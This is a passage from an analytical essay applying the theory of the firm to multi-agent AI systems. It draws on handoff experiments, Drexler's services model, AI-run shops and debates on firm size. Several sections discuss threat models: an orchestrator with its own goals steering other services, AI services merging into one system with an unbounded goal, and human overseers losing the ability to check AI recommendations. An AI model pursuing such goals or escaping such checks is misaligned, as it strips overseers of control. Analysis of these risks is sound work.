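where c is the number of tokens in the agent's context. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. An agent that takes over from another starts with the instructions and a 300-token summary, and each handoff adds 0.02 to the total. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers for illustration.

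A single agent has 1,400 tokens in its context at the first transaction, so that step has a log-loss of 0.009, which means a slightly less than 1 percent chance of failure. On the hundredth transaction, the chance of failure is about 19 percent. The log-losses of the first 20 steps add up to 0.56, so the agent has a 57 percent chance of getting all 20 right.

Now suppose that each agent handles five transactions. The first agent's log-loss is 0.065. Each of the next three adds 0.0725 for its own work, which is slightly higher because it also reads a summary, and 0.02 for the handoff. The total is 0.3425, so the team finishes all 20 transactions correctly about 71 percent of the time. With 100 transactions, the single agent's total is 10.8, which gives it about a 0.002 percent chance of success. The team's total is about 1.82, which gives it about a 16 percent chance.

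Dividing the work further would not help. With one transaction per agent, the chance of success falls to about 55 percent for 20 transactions and 5 percent for 100, because there is a handoff after every step and each handoff lowers the chance of success. For long tasks, Anchan and Sen show that the best number of steps per agent is roughly the square root of 2h/(λk), where h is the log-loss from each handoff, λ is the extra log-loss per token of context and k is the number of tokens each step adds. In the example, the best number is about 4.5.

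The same model can reproduce the opposing results. If a longer context caused no extra errors, λ would be zero and every handoff would be a pure loss, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion. If handoffs lost nothing, as in the Towers of Hanoi, very small jobs would make sense. The model also gives identical copies a reason to take narrow jobs, since each copy then has less text to keep track of. Becker and Murphy's model doesn't include this reason.

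### Testing the ledger

Anchan and Sen then ran a harder version of the ledger on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model. Besides deposits and withdrawals, this version included entries that released or reversed an earlier transaction. These entries identified the transaction only by a code, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. The model got 2.7 percent of steps wrong with less than 2,000 tokens of context and 71 percent wrong with more than 36,000.

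They used these error rates, and a separate measurement of how much handoffs reduce success, to predict how often a single agent and a team of agents handling five steps each would succeed. They left percentage fees out of the main score because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too. For each length, they ran the same 100 ledgers with the single agent and with the team.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Five-step agents, predicted | Five-step agents, observed |
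|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The team won at all three lengths, and the predictions were within nine percentage points. That is a good result for a simple model, but it comes from one task and one AI model. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after the runs were complete, so these were not strictly forecasts. They also predicted that the team would start to beat a single agent at ten transactions, but they tested nothing shorter than 20, so they did not test the lengths at which the single agent should win. The loss from handoffs is especially uncertain. They estimated it at 0.036, with a range from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are consistent with no loss.

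The kind of text in the context seems to matter as much as its length. In a pilot with the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems. The model got the arithmetic wrong about as often as it did without the prose, roughly 6 percent of the time, but it left out the requested answer line in a quarter of its responses. The instruction to include that line came before the prose. Repeating it next to the question might fix the problem with less compute than adding a second agent.

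The results may also soon be out of date. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used models no newer than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also tested their predictions on frontier models that they had not used to fit their statistical model. The predicted team scores were off by about six percentage points on average, but the test covered only one benchmark, for web research. Anchan and Sen expect single agents to manage longer tasks as models get better at using long contexts. If so, the number of steps at which a ledger is worth dividing should rise with each generation of models.

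### Gains that need no specialists

The five-step agents in the ledger experiment were all the same model doing the same job. They gained from fresh contexts, and a single agent could get much of that benefit by writing itself a note, clearing its context and carrying on. Anchan and Sen make the same point about separate branches of a task, where they call the second agent "incidental". The agents in the financial analysis that produced Kim and colleagues' largest gain had different assignments but could have swapped them. They gained from covering several sources in parallel.

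Repeated sampling explains many other gains. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit covered nine studies, including those by Kim, Tran, Jwalapuram and their colleagues. It found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one model and the study also reported a baseline with several attempts. In 53 of them, the team did not beat that stronger baseline. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt scored 67.0 percent on average, a debate among five agents scored 71.5 percent, and a simple vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate scored 74.7 percent. Six of the nine studies were themselves skeptical audits, so these counts probably overstate how often published gains disappear.

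Sampling also has limits, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Anchan and Sen give an example in which each attempt fails 5.5 percent of the time and the correlation between attempts is 0.12. If the correlation comes from occasional errors that all the copies share, adding more votes cannot bring the failure rate below about 0.7 percent. Specialists could help if their errors were less alike.

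Some evidence suggests that giving agents different roles can improve results by more than extra computing alone would. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a system for predicting diagnoses from clinical notes, in which three specialist agents vote and a further step settles the cases they dispute. Asking one agent the same question repeatedly used about 19,000 tokens per note, ten times as many as a single attempt, and barely improved the results. The panel used 15,500 tokens per note and performed best of all the methods, so extra computing alone can't explain its success. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B, so the specialists had different instructions but the same underlying model.

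Mixing different models has been less successful so far. When Kim and colleagues combined stronger and weaker models in centralized teams for web research, the teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. But this tested the effect of unequal ability. A test of specialization would combine models that are each best at some part of the job and compare the team with an equally expensive general model.

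Specialists in a firm also know things their colleagues don't, and a team has to combine that knowledge. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of a small model, llama3.1:8b, that had to choose among four candidates. All five saw evidence that favored a wrong candidate. Each also saw part of the evidence that favored the right one, and together they had all of it. A single agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time. After debating, the five agents chose correctly only 18.2 percent of the time, worse than random guessing. All five mentioned all of their private evidence in just 6 percent of cases. A stronger model might well share more.

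## Who puts the specialists' work together?

Together, the five agents that debated and chose the wrong candidate had all the evidence they needed, but none of them had the job of collecting it. Companies usually give that job to a manager, and the services model gives it to an orchestrator. Critics have doubted that an orchestrator able to do the whole job would still be a bounded service.

Suppose a bakery chain is considering another shop. Someone has to decide whether to open it, then divide the work among an architect, a baker, a recruiter and a lawyer. The architect wants a large window in the wall where the baker wants the ovens, so someone has to settle the disagreement. Someone also has to notice that the shop needs permission for its sign, because none of the specialists sees that as their job.

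In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase called the person who puts the specialists' work together the "entrepreneur-co-ordinator". Prices direct production between firms, but inside a firm an employee moves to another department because a manager says so. Coase explained the size of firms by comparing the cost of such direction with the cost of using the market. He divided the co-ordinator's job into enterprise, which means forecasting and making new contracts, and management, which means rearranging the resources that the firm already controls.

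The orchestrators in Kim and colleagues' experiments did only some of this. They assigned work and checked it, but the task and the definition of success came from the benchmark.

### Passing hard problems upward

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explained why firms might have layers of managers even if everyone starts with the same ability. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to a solver, who has learned to solve rarer ones and may pass the hardest further up. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) quotes Alfred Sloan's description of his job running General Motors. Sloan wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him and that "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

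A hypothetical repair service has 21 people, each of whom can take on one problem an hour. Eighty percent of problems are common, 15 percent are rare, and no one can solve the other 5 percent. Learning to solve the rare ones takes training time equivalent to 0.1 solved problems an hour per person. The service solves 16.8 problems an hour if everyone learns only the common ones, and 19.95 if everyone learns the rare ones too, or 17.85 after accounting for training time.

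If one person, the solver, learns the rare problems and answers questions from the other 20, those 20 solve 16 problems an hour and pass on four. The solver spends 15 minutes on each, which fills the hour, and solves three. The total is 19, or 18.9 after accounting for the solver's training, which is better than either alternative. But if each question took 30 minutes, a solver could support only ten workers, and the advantage over training everyone would almost disappear.

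The hierarchy also depends on people not knowing in advance who can solve a problem. When that is obvious, as with a burst pipe, the customer can go straight to the right specialist.

Copies of a general AI model could all handle the rare problems already, so a hierarchy would no longer save training, but it could still save computing. At the earlier prices of one cent per job for a small model and three cents for a large one, sending every job to the small model first and a fifth of them on to the large one costs 1.6 cents per job, about half the price of using only the large model. This works only if the small model can detect its own failures. Garicano's workers always know when they are stuck, but a language model may return a confident wrong answer, and the problem then never reaches the large model.

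### How much breadth do human integrators have?

In *Entrepreneurship* (2005), Edward Lazear proposed that founders are jacks-of-all-trades. In the simplest version of his model, each person has two skills. A specialist earns the value of the better one, and a founder earns the value of the weaker one multiplied by λ, the market value of putting skills together. If λ is 1.5, someone with skills of 9 and 2 earns 9 as a specialist but 3 as a founder. Someone with two skills of 5 earns 5 as a specialist and 7.5 as a founder. Founders can hire experts, but they need to know enough about each field to choose them and use their work.

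Lazear tested this using the job histories and course records of about 5,000 graduates of Stanford's business school. The number of different roles a graduate had held was by far the best predictor of starting a business. Graduates who had spread their courses over more subjects were also more likely to become founders.

Varied experience may not be what made them founders, though. People who like variety might change roles often and also start businesses, and someone who already plans to start one might collect experience on purpose. In *The Jack-of-All-Trades Entrepreneur*, Olmo Silva (2007) followed the same people in Italy over time and found that acquiring a broader mix of skills did not make them more likely to become entrepreneurs. This suggests that much of Lazear's pattern comes from the traits of people who seek breadth.

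Large companies also pay for breadth. In *Generalists versus Specialists*, Cláudia Custódio, Miguel Ferreira and Pedro Matos (2013) used résumés to score the chief executives of S&P 1500 companies from 1993 to 2007. The scores reflected how many positions, firms and industries each executive had worked in, and whether they had been a chief executive before or had worked for a conglomerate. Executives who scored in the upper half earned 19 percent more than the rest, a difference of nearly a million dollars a year. The premium was larger when a company hired someone for a complex task such as a restructuring or an acquisition.

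Pay is an imperfect measure of usefulness. Generalists can move to more kinds of company, so they may earn more simply because they can get rival offers more easily. Custódio and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between companies and between executives, but companies still chose when to hire a generalist, and may have hired one when the job was growing in ways the data don't record.

For *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020), Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and colleagues collected diaries of how 1,114 chief executives in six countries spent their time. They used a machine-learning algorithm to place each executive on a scale between two types. "Leaders" spend more time with other senior executives, in meetings that bring several functions together. "Managers" have more one-to-one meetings with people in core functions such as production. Firms whose chief executive was one standard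 deviation closer to the leader type had about 7 percent higher sales from the same labor and capital.

The difference appeared only about three years after a new chief executive arrived, which counts against the idea that leaders join firms already doing better. But a board might hire a leader because it has just decided to expand. Bandiera and colleagues also concluded that leaders are not better for every firm. They estimate that the productivity gap comes from firms that needed a leader but got a manager.

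### Is the overseer just another service?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo doubted that an orchestrator could stay as limited as the services it directs. He argued that combining bounded services to perform a new task is difficult and requires a broad understanding of the world. The orchestrator would also need to carry out and monitor complex plans, so developers would probably have to train it on arbitrarily long episodes and judge it on results far in the future. If it turned out to have goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them.

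Drexler answers that coordination can also be a service, and that managing across tasks requires little of the knowledge needed to do them. One service might propose a plan, a second estimate its cost and a third check progress. Ngo expected this reply, and thought the real disagreement would then be about whether an overseer built from bounded parts could compete with one that wasn't built this way.

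The evidence from people partly supports both Ngo and Drexler. Successful integrators often have broad experience, as Ngo would expect, but in Lazear's model they need only adequate skill in each field, which is close to Drexler's view. The leaders Bandiera and colleagues studied spend their time on work recognizably different from the specialists'. The three-year delay is a difficulty for Drexler. If the quality of an executive's decisions takes that long to show in the accounts, developers who want to train an AI on business results will need long episodes or a good substitute for the results. Boards use such substitutes with people, for example by approving a budget one year at a time, and an operator could do the same with AI.

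Companies pay extra for generalist executives partly because breadth takes a career to acquire, but every copy of a general AI model has it from the start. Broad knowledge also doesn't make a system pursue broad goals, as Drexler's translation example was meant to show. Ngo's worry about the overseer is therefore stronger when it concerns long plans and control over other services than when it concerns how much the overseer knows.

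Ngo also thought efficiency would push people out. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, there is no reason to keep the chief executive. The services would then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

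Even so, Drexler argues in one chapter that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. An AI system can suggest options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, and a person can choose among them. His argument seems right for a decision such as whether to build a factory, where a week of deliberation adds little time to a project of several years. It seems less convincing for a company whose competitors change their products and prices every hour.

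### Putting AI in the manager's role

Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, have been testing AI managers since 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent called Claudius, running on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius was good at finding suppliers but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. After an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly every customer was staff, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

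Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second phase that added a layer of management. An agent named Seymour Cash became chief executive, set targets for Claudius and ruled on its financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But the two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", and Seymour Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits.

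The shop did start making money, though Anthropic suspects this happened despite the chief executive. Claudius also had newer models, better tools and instructions to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and its customers had begun to tire of pressing it for deals. Because these changes overlapped, the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

Garicano's model may explain why the new layer helped so little. In the model, a solver is useful because she knows things the workers don't, but Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent saw a problem. A human colleague had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Adding a specialist worked better. An agent called Clothius took over custom merchandise and made a decent profit on many items. Anthropic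 attributes this partly to the clear separation between Clothius's role and Claudius's.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the company's agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and general judgment. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit by then, even though staff regularly intervened. The company has since given agents larger businesses. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent in each business acts as chief executive over sub-agents for procurement, customer communication and logistics. This structure is close to the orchestrator and services in Drexler's model.

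One lead agent, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco, and its duties include hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs gave it $100,000 and told it to make a profit. In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Luna recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up its rules and reconsider the worker. One of Andon Labs' founders said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

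By September, the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A clerk told another magazine that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since April 2026. It arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, some of it on setting up. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison,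 2026). The café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

The losses are weak evidence about AI management, because many new shops and cafés lose money and Andon Labs has no second café with a human manager and the same budget for comparison. Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, and a stronger model might do better.

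Mona's mistakes are more informative. Gemini surely has the general knowledge that people cook eggs on stoves, so Mona failed to use a fact about this particular kitchen. Andon Labs blames the repeated and unneeded orders on Mona's limited context, because old orders drop out of the text available to the model. A sub-agent that buys bread can work from today's stock and tomorrow's expected sales, but a manager has to remember what the business decided in the spring. Weak memory therefore hurts the integrator more than the specialists, and the integrator's broad knowledge does little to make up for it.

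### Who supervises whom?

Ide and Talamàs add AI to Garicano's hierarchy to see how it would change people's roles. In their model, people differ in knowledge and have limited time. AI agents all have the same amount of knowledge, and computing power is plentiful compared with human time. An autonomous AI can do the routine work or help others with hard problems, while a non-autonomous AI can only help.

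A basic autonomous AI knows about as much as human workers do. The most knowledgeable people then switch to supporting AI workers, so the remaining human workers have to take their questions to less knowledgeable solvers, some of whom used to be the best workers. In the repair service, an AI that solves the common 80 percent of problems would need one human solver for every 20 agents.

An advanced AI knows as much as the human solvers. The least knowledgeable people ask the AI for help, and the weakest human solvers go back to routine work. Only people who know more than the AI can usefully supervise it. If the AI solves 95 percent of the repair service's problems and a rare expert can solve 99 percent, that expert could support 80 agents and would solve four out of every five problems they pass on. If the AI knew more than everyone, people would have no exceptions left to solve.

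The model thus gives people no permanent place at the top. It also supports Ngo's point about efficiency, because total output is higher when AI is autonomous than when it can only advise, although the least knowledgeable people tend to gain more from an AI that only advises. But supervisors in the model only answer questions. The model assumes that everyone recognizes the problems they can't solve and that the AI has no aims that conflict with anyone else's, so it can't show how valuable it is to have people check an AI that may be mistaken or misbehaving.

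It also leaves out the right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes that right from effective control over decisions, which tends to go to whoever has the relevant information. At the San Francisco shop, Andon Labs is the legal employer and reviewed the dismissal before carrying it out. Luna gives the clerk instructions, but he can see the shop better than Luna can, and he sometimes ignores a request to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

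A more capable AI would increasingly be better informed than the people it advises. A company could keep its human chief executive, as Drexler expects, but the AI could still end up making the decisions if the chief executive can no longer find anything wrong with its recommendations.

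## What decides whether AI capabilities sit in one firm or many?

The services model describes how AI systems divide work and leaves open who owns them. A company whose chief executive follows an AI's recommendations may own that AI or rent it from a supplier who can raise the price next year, and the model fits either case. TJ and Rose used evidence about ownership when they pointed to the absence of a global monopoly. The theory of the firm, the part of economics that deals with such evidence, tries to explain why a company does some work itself and buys the rest.

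### The costs of using a market

Coase starts with the costs of using a market to explain why managers direct some work and prices coordinate the rest. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each purchase. An employer replaces many of those contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This helps most when the buyer can't say in advance what it will need. For example, a company that hires a driver for a year doesn't have to list the journeys in the contract.

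Coase suggested that one big firm doesn't produce everything because organizing an extra transaction gets more expensive as a firm grows, and its managers make more mistakes about where to use its resources. A firm therefore expands until doing one more thing itself costs as much as buying it, or as much as another firm would spend on organizing it. He expected internal costs to rise faster when a firm's activities are far apart or very different, and when prices change often. A general AI model could plausibly make differences between activities less of a limit, since the same system can manage a shipping office and a dairy.

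Firm size reflects taxes as well as efficiency. Coase noted that a sales tax applies to purchases between firms but not to the same work done within one, so it makes firms larger than they would otherwise be.

It is also always possible to find some transaction cost that explains an arrangement after the fact. Williamson (2009) tried to solve this problem in *Transaction Cost Economics* by predicting which transactions would be costly to leave to the market. People can't foresee everything, so complex contracts have gaps. These gaps matter little for generic goods, because a dissatisfied buyer or seller can go elsewhere. They matter much more when someone has invested in an asset that is useful mainly in one relationship, such as a mold for a single customer's part. Each side then depends on the other, and if conditions change and enough money is at stake, one of them may exploit the gaps,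 which economists call opportunism.

Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, lists the three features of a transaction that Williamson thought decisive. Asset specificity is how far an investment is tied to one transaction, uncertainty is how hard it is to write and monitor the terms, and frequency is how often the transaction recurs. Specific assets favor doing the work in-house. Frequent transactions can favor it too, because they spread the cost of setting up a department. Klotz cites a review of 191 articles on IT outsourcing, which found that specificity and uncertainty were among the most consistent predictors of what companies chose.

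### Who should own the mine?

The economist Oliver Hart illustrates the danger of specific investments with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine to burn its coal. Suppose a boiler suited to this coal costs the plant 40, saves it 60 over the boiler's life, and is useless with any other coal. Once the boiler is in place, the mine can demand a higher price. If the two sides split the 60 evenly, the plant gets back only 30 of the 40 it spent. Its owner expects this and doesn't install the boiler, although the plant and the mine together would have gained 20. A long-term contract solves this hold-up problem only if it covers whatever the two sides later disagree about.

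In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Hart proposed that ownership matters because of those gaps. The owner of an asset decides how to use it in any situation the contract doesn't cover, a power they called residual control rights. If the plant buys the mine, it can install the boiler and keep the full 60. But the mine's former owner, now an employee, can no longer bargain for a share of the gains from a better way of digging, and so has less reason to look for one. The purchase therefore strengthens the plant's incentive to invest but weakens the former owner's. According to an explainer from UNSW, the Australian university, the party whose specific investment is more important should own the other. Hart and John Moore later extended the argument to many assets and concluded that highly complementary assets should have one owner, according to VoxEU, an economics website.

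A hospital might spend a year reorganizing its records and retraining its staff around one supplier's diagnostic model, and the supplier could then raise the price or retire the model. Under the ownership rule, the hospital still shouldn't own the supplier, because the supplier's investment serves many other customers and is far more important. The hospital would do better to make its own investment less specific, for instance by keeping its records in a form that rival models can read. The hold-up problem weakens as it becomes easier to replace one general model with another.

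### A test on law firms

Theories about transaction costs are hard to test because nobody records most of the costs. *Specialization, Firms, and Markets*, by Garicano and Hubbard, tests them indirectly with confidential 1992 census data on how many lawyers in each US law office specialized in each field. If clients' needs alone determined what a firm covers, a county with twice as many of the same clients might have more specialist lawyers, but no larger a share of its lawyers should work in single-field firms. If the share is larger, the costs of dealings between lawyers must matter too.

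A study of lawyers compared small, fairly isolated counties, controlling for the local mix of industries. In counties with twice the employment, the share of lawyers who specialized was about 9.5 percentage points higher. The share working in single-field firms was also higher, by about half as much. So when lawyers specialize, they often deal through the market on work that one firm, or one lawyer, used to handle alone.

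In business fields that mostly involve disputes, such as insurance, the rise in single-field firms was 41 percent of the rise in specialists, compared with only 14 percent in fields that mostly involve drafting agreements. Garicano and Hubbard could not distinguish the lower figure from zero. Their preferred explanation for the difference is that drafting agreements requires more referrals. A company facing a negligence suit already knows what kind of lawyer it needs, but a client planning a deal often can't tell whether it raises a tax problem or an environmental one, so the first lawyer has to pass parts of it on. Lawyers who send work to an outsider give away valuable business, which tempts them to keep work that someone else would do better. Partners who share revenue lose less by referring work to each other.

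Patent lawyers don't fit Garicano and Hubbard's explanation. Their work mostly comes before any dispute, yet 70 percent of them worked in patent-only firms. Garicano and Hubbard also had no direct data on referrals. If their explanation is broadly right, though, a general AI model that can identify which specialist a problem needs would remove one reason for keeping specialists in the same firm. The model's owner might still be tempted to send the work to its own services, just as a lawyer is tempted to keep the client.

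### Train, rent or buy

An insurer that wants AI to assess claims could train its own model, buy a finished service from a specialist vendor, or rent a general model and build its own software around it. Klotz classes the last option as a hybrid of making and buying. The insurer owns the code and controls the rules for paying claims, but it pays the model's supplier for each use, and the supplier may see both the code and the rules. Klotz thinks this ties a company down less than a finished application does, because the code is portable and several suppliers offer comparable models. Running an open model on its own hardware would keep the insurer's rules private, but open models tend to lag behind the best commercial ones.

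Suppose the insurer can buy the finished service for 100, but finding a vendor, negotiating and checking the work cost another 30. Doing the job in-house costs 115, which is less than the 130 total for buying, so the insurer does it in-house. AI agents then take over most of the searching, negotiating and checking, and these transaction costs fall to 10. Buying now costs 110, so the insurer buys. But AI also makes it cheaper for the insurer to write and run its own software. If the in-house cost falls to 95, the insurer goes back to doing the job in-house.

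The vendor can use AI as well. If it cuts its price from 100 to 80, buying costs 90 and wins again. The insurer buys whenever

P + T < M

where P is the vendor's price, T is the transaction costs and M is the cost of making. AI will probably lower all three, and that alone doesn't show whether firms will do more for themselves or less. The direction depends on whether P and T together fall by more than M.

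In early 2026, investors sold software shares because they feared that companies would use coding agents to replace the software they rent, and an S&P index of the sector fell by about 25 percent in the first quarter. Klotz considers the fear overstated for most kinds of software. By common estimates, running, maintaining and improving an application accounts for 60 to 80 percent of its lifetime cost. If development is 30 percent of the cost and AI removes two-thirds of that, the in-house cost falls by only 20 percent, before counting anything AI saves on maintenance. Klotz expects companies to build their own simple tools and the software that sets them apart from rivals, but to keep buying regulated and critical systems. The argument is based on theory and current AI abilities and includes no data on what companies have done.

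### The case for smaller firms

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict that AI will shift work toward small, specialized firms in fields where knowledge changes fast. Their headless firm has three layers, from the top down: an interface that adapts to each user, a thin layer of shared technical standards, and a market of competing specialist agents. Standards and automatic checks do much of the coordination that managers do in other firms.

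The argument starts with the number of connections. If 20 suppliers each need a custom link to every other, someone has to maintain 190 links. If all of them connect to one shared standard, 20 are enough. The harder problem is then to check the results. Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking one task as

b · k^γ + d · q · k²

where k is the number of suppliers involved, q is the share of them whose results have to agree with one another, and b and d are constants. The exponent γ is below 1 if suppliers can share the same tests. With b and d equal to 1, γ equal to one half, and no need for agreement, going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the cost from 2 to 4. If a quarter of the suppliers have to agree, it rises from 6 to 68.

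They therefore expect the arrangement to work for research, analytics and drafting, where people can review and undo the results, and to fail for a bank's ledger. They argue that outside specialists can spread the cost of keeping up with new knowledge over many clients. Their evidence so far is anecdotal. For example, they report that connecting each new tool through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI to tools and data, often takes about the same small effort. They also founded a company that builds infrastructure for such arrangements.

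The formula has no term for ownership, so a single company that put its 20 departments behind a shared standard would save the same 170 links. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that AI lowers costs inside firms too, but argue that large organizations still adapt slowly and struggle to align incentives. The prediction of smaller firms depends on that argument, which they take from earlier research and don't derive from their cost model.

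*Going Headless* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) is more cautious. It considers companies that sell specialized AI for fields such as accounting or law. Some investors advise these companies to give up their own interfaces and become services that general-purpose agents call. Customers used to buy the whole package because assembling the parts themselves cost too much, but an agent can now assemble them.

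But whoever runs that agent gains power over the specialists. They can see which functions people ask for most, build their own version of a popular service, or direct users to a competitor. An open standard doesn't prevent this, so specialists that unbundle their products may make it easier for a larger firm to absorb the work later. Hydari and Muzaffar advise specialists to keep whatever makes their results accountable, such as a licensed professional's signature.

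### The case for larger firms

Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that many obstacles to a firm's growth come from human nature. People communicate slowly, know things they can't put into words, and would often prefer not to work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them not to shirk.

Scale could favor large firms because a firm's agents produce data as they work. The firm uses the data to improve its agents and can copy each improvement to all of them, so the firm with the most work may improve fastest. Scope could also favor large firms, because an agent trained for one industry may be useful in another, and easier coordination lets one firm keep a wider range of capabilities.

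Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. As the cost of keeping different capabilities together falls, and as different markets come to value similar capabilities, the model's economy changes suddenly from many specialized firms to a few that each operate in many industries.

A much cruder example shows how a gradual change could have such an abrupt effect. Suppose ten firms own one capability each, and every pair of capabilities produces an extra 10 when one firm owns both but costs 11 to manage together. Ten capabilities make 45 pairs, so a single firm that owned them all would be 45 worse off than the ten separate firms. If the cost per pair falls to 9, the single firm is 45 better off, and no intermediate size is best at either cost. Real capabilities differ in how well they combine, which would make the change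 less abrupt, but past growth in firm size could still be a poor guide to future growth.

But firms' internal costs won't disappear. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI agent to writing an incomplete contract, because developers can't specify in advance everything they want from it. A firm would still have to check that its agents were pursuing the right goal, however hard they worked.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel makes a simpler argument that firms will probably become much larger than they are now. A company that could copy the staff it needs would have little reason to pay another firm's markup. Exact copies might also communicate with very little misunderstanding by passing internal representations directly to one another.

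Avoiding markups seems a weak reason for firms to be large, though. If many suppliers can copy equally good AI staff, competition should keep markups low and leave little to save. Copying favors large firms more strongly when one company has a model or data that it won't sell and can use across many industries.

Patel doesn't think a single giant firm is inevitable, and cites an argument by the writer Gwern Branwen. Planning inside a company can be more efficient than a market in the short run, but the planners need a measure of success that they can't set themselves, such as profit and loss. A company that grows too large may become very good at meeting its own targets while those targets drift away from what customers want.

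This check works only if customers can leave. A firm that supplied everything could profit from bad products, so its planners would learn very little from its profits. A large company can preserve some of the check by buying from outside suppliers a little of what it also makes itself. For example, the insurer could send one claim in ten to an outside service and compare the results, as long as enough other customers keep that service in business.

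### What handoffs cost when nobody is selfish

Much of the theory of the firm concerns people who shirk, bluff or break agreements. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, asks which costs would remain between AI agents that have no such motives, and calls the answer contextual transaction cost. It is the cost of making information about a task usable as it passes from one agent to another. For each step in a piece of work,

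cost = w₁τ + w₂H + w₃C + w₄D + w₅V + w₆G

where τ is the tokens and time used, H is the handoff itself, C is what gets lost when an agent shortens its material, D is drift in meaning, V is the effort of checking, and G is the cost of governance, such as managing permissions. The weights, w₁ to w₆, set how much each item counts. The total for the work is the sum over all its steps.

In the insurer's system, one agent might report that water damage "probably" came from a burst pipe. A second agent leaves out "probably" in its summary, and a third pays the claim. The loss came from C and D, not from any agent lying or slacking off, and avoiding it would have required spending more on V.

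Liu tested the idea with 8,000 simulated tasks and a small number of runs on real models. In the real runs with commercial models, a single agent scored 92.0 for quality and a group of agents with a shared memory scored 94.1. For efficiency, the single agent scored 81.4 and the group 45.1, but that score divides by a cost that includes contextual transaction cost, so arrangements with more of it score worse partly by definition. There were only 12 runs of each kind. Still, in these runs the groups' extra coordination improved quality only slightly on tasks that one agent could already do.

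These problems arise within firms as well as between them, so they alone are a reason to have fewer handoffs, whoever owns the agents. A boundary between firms can make them worse. Two agents in the same company can share a complete log of their work, but an outside vendor may send only its conclusion, to protect its data and methods, which leaves the insurer with less to check. This is a reason to bring the work in-house even if every agent is honest and the parts of the work are not technically interdependent.

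An agent without self-interest may also have a selfish owner, who can instruct it to double the price once the customer depends on it. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs suggest in *Transformative AI and Firms* that opportunism may matter less once AI conducts most transactions. This is plausible for shirking, but less so for hold-up, such as this price increase, which only requires that the owners want money. The paper also suggests that AI infrastructure could become the most valuable of all assets. If so, control over it would give its owners more opportunities for hold-up.

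### One owner or one model

Ownership and architecture can vary separately. One company could run a thousand specialized services, or many companies could rent the same general model. The sudden shift in Chen, Elliott and Koh's model could leave a few giant companies that each run the kind of collection of services Drexler describes. Even if a global monopoly never appears, its absence is therefore only weak evidence for the services model.

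Drexler's independent checks need different models and different owners to guard against both shared errors and shared interests. AI systems built on the same model can make the same mistakes, and if one company runs several models, its managers can tell each of them to overlook something.

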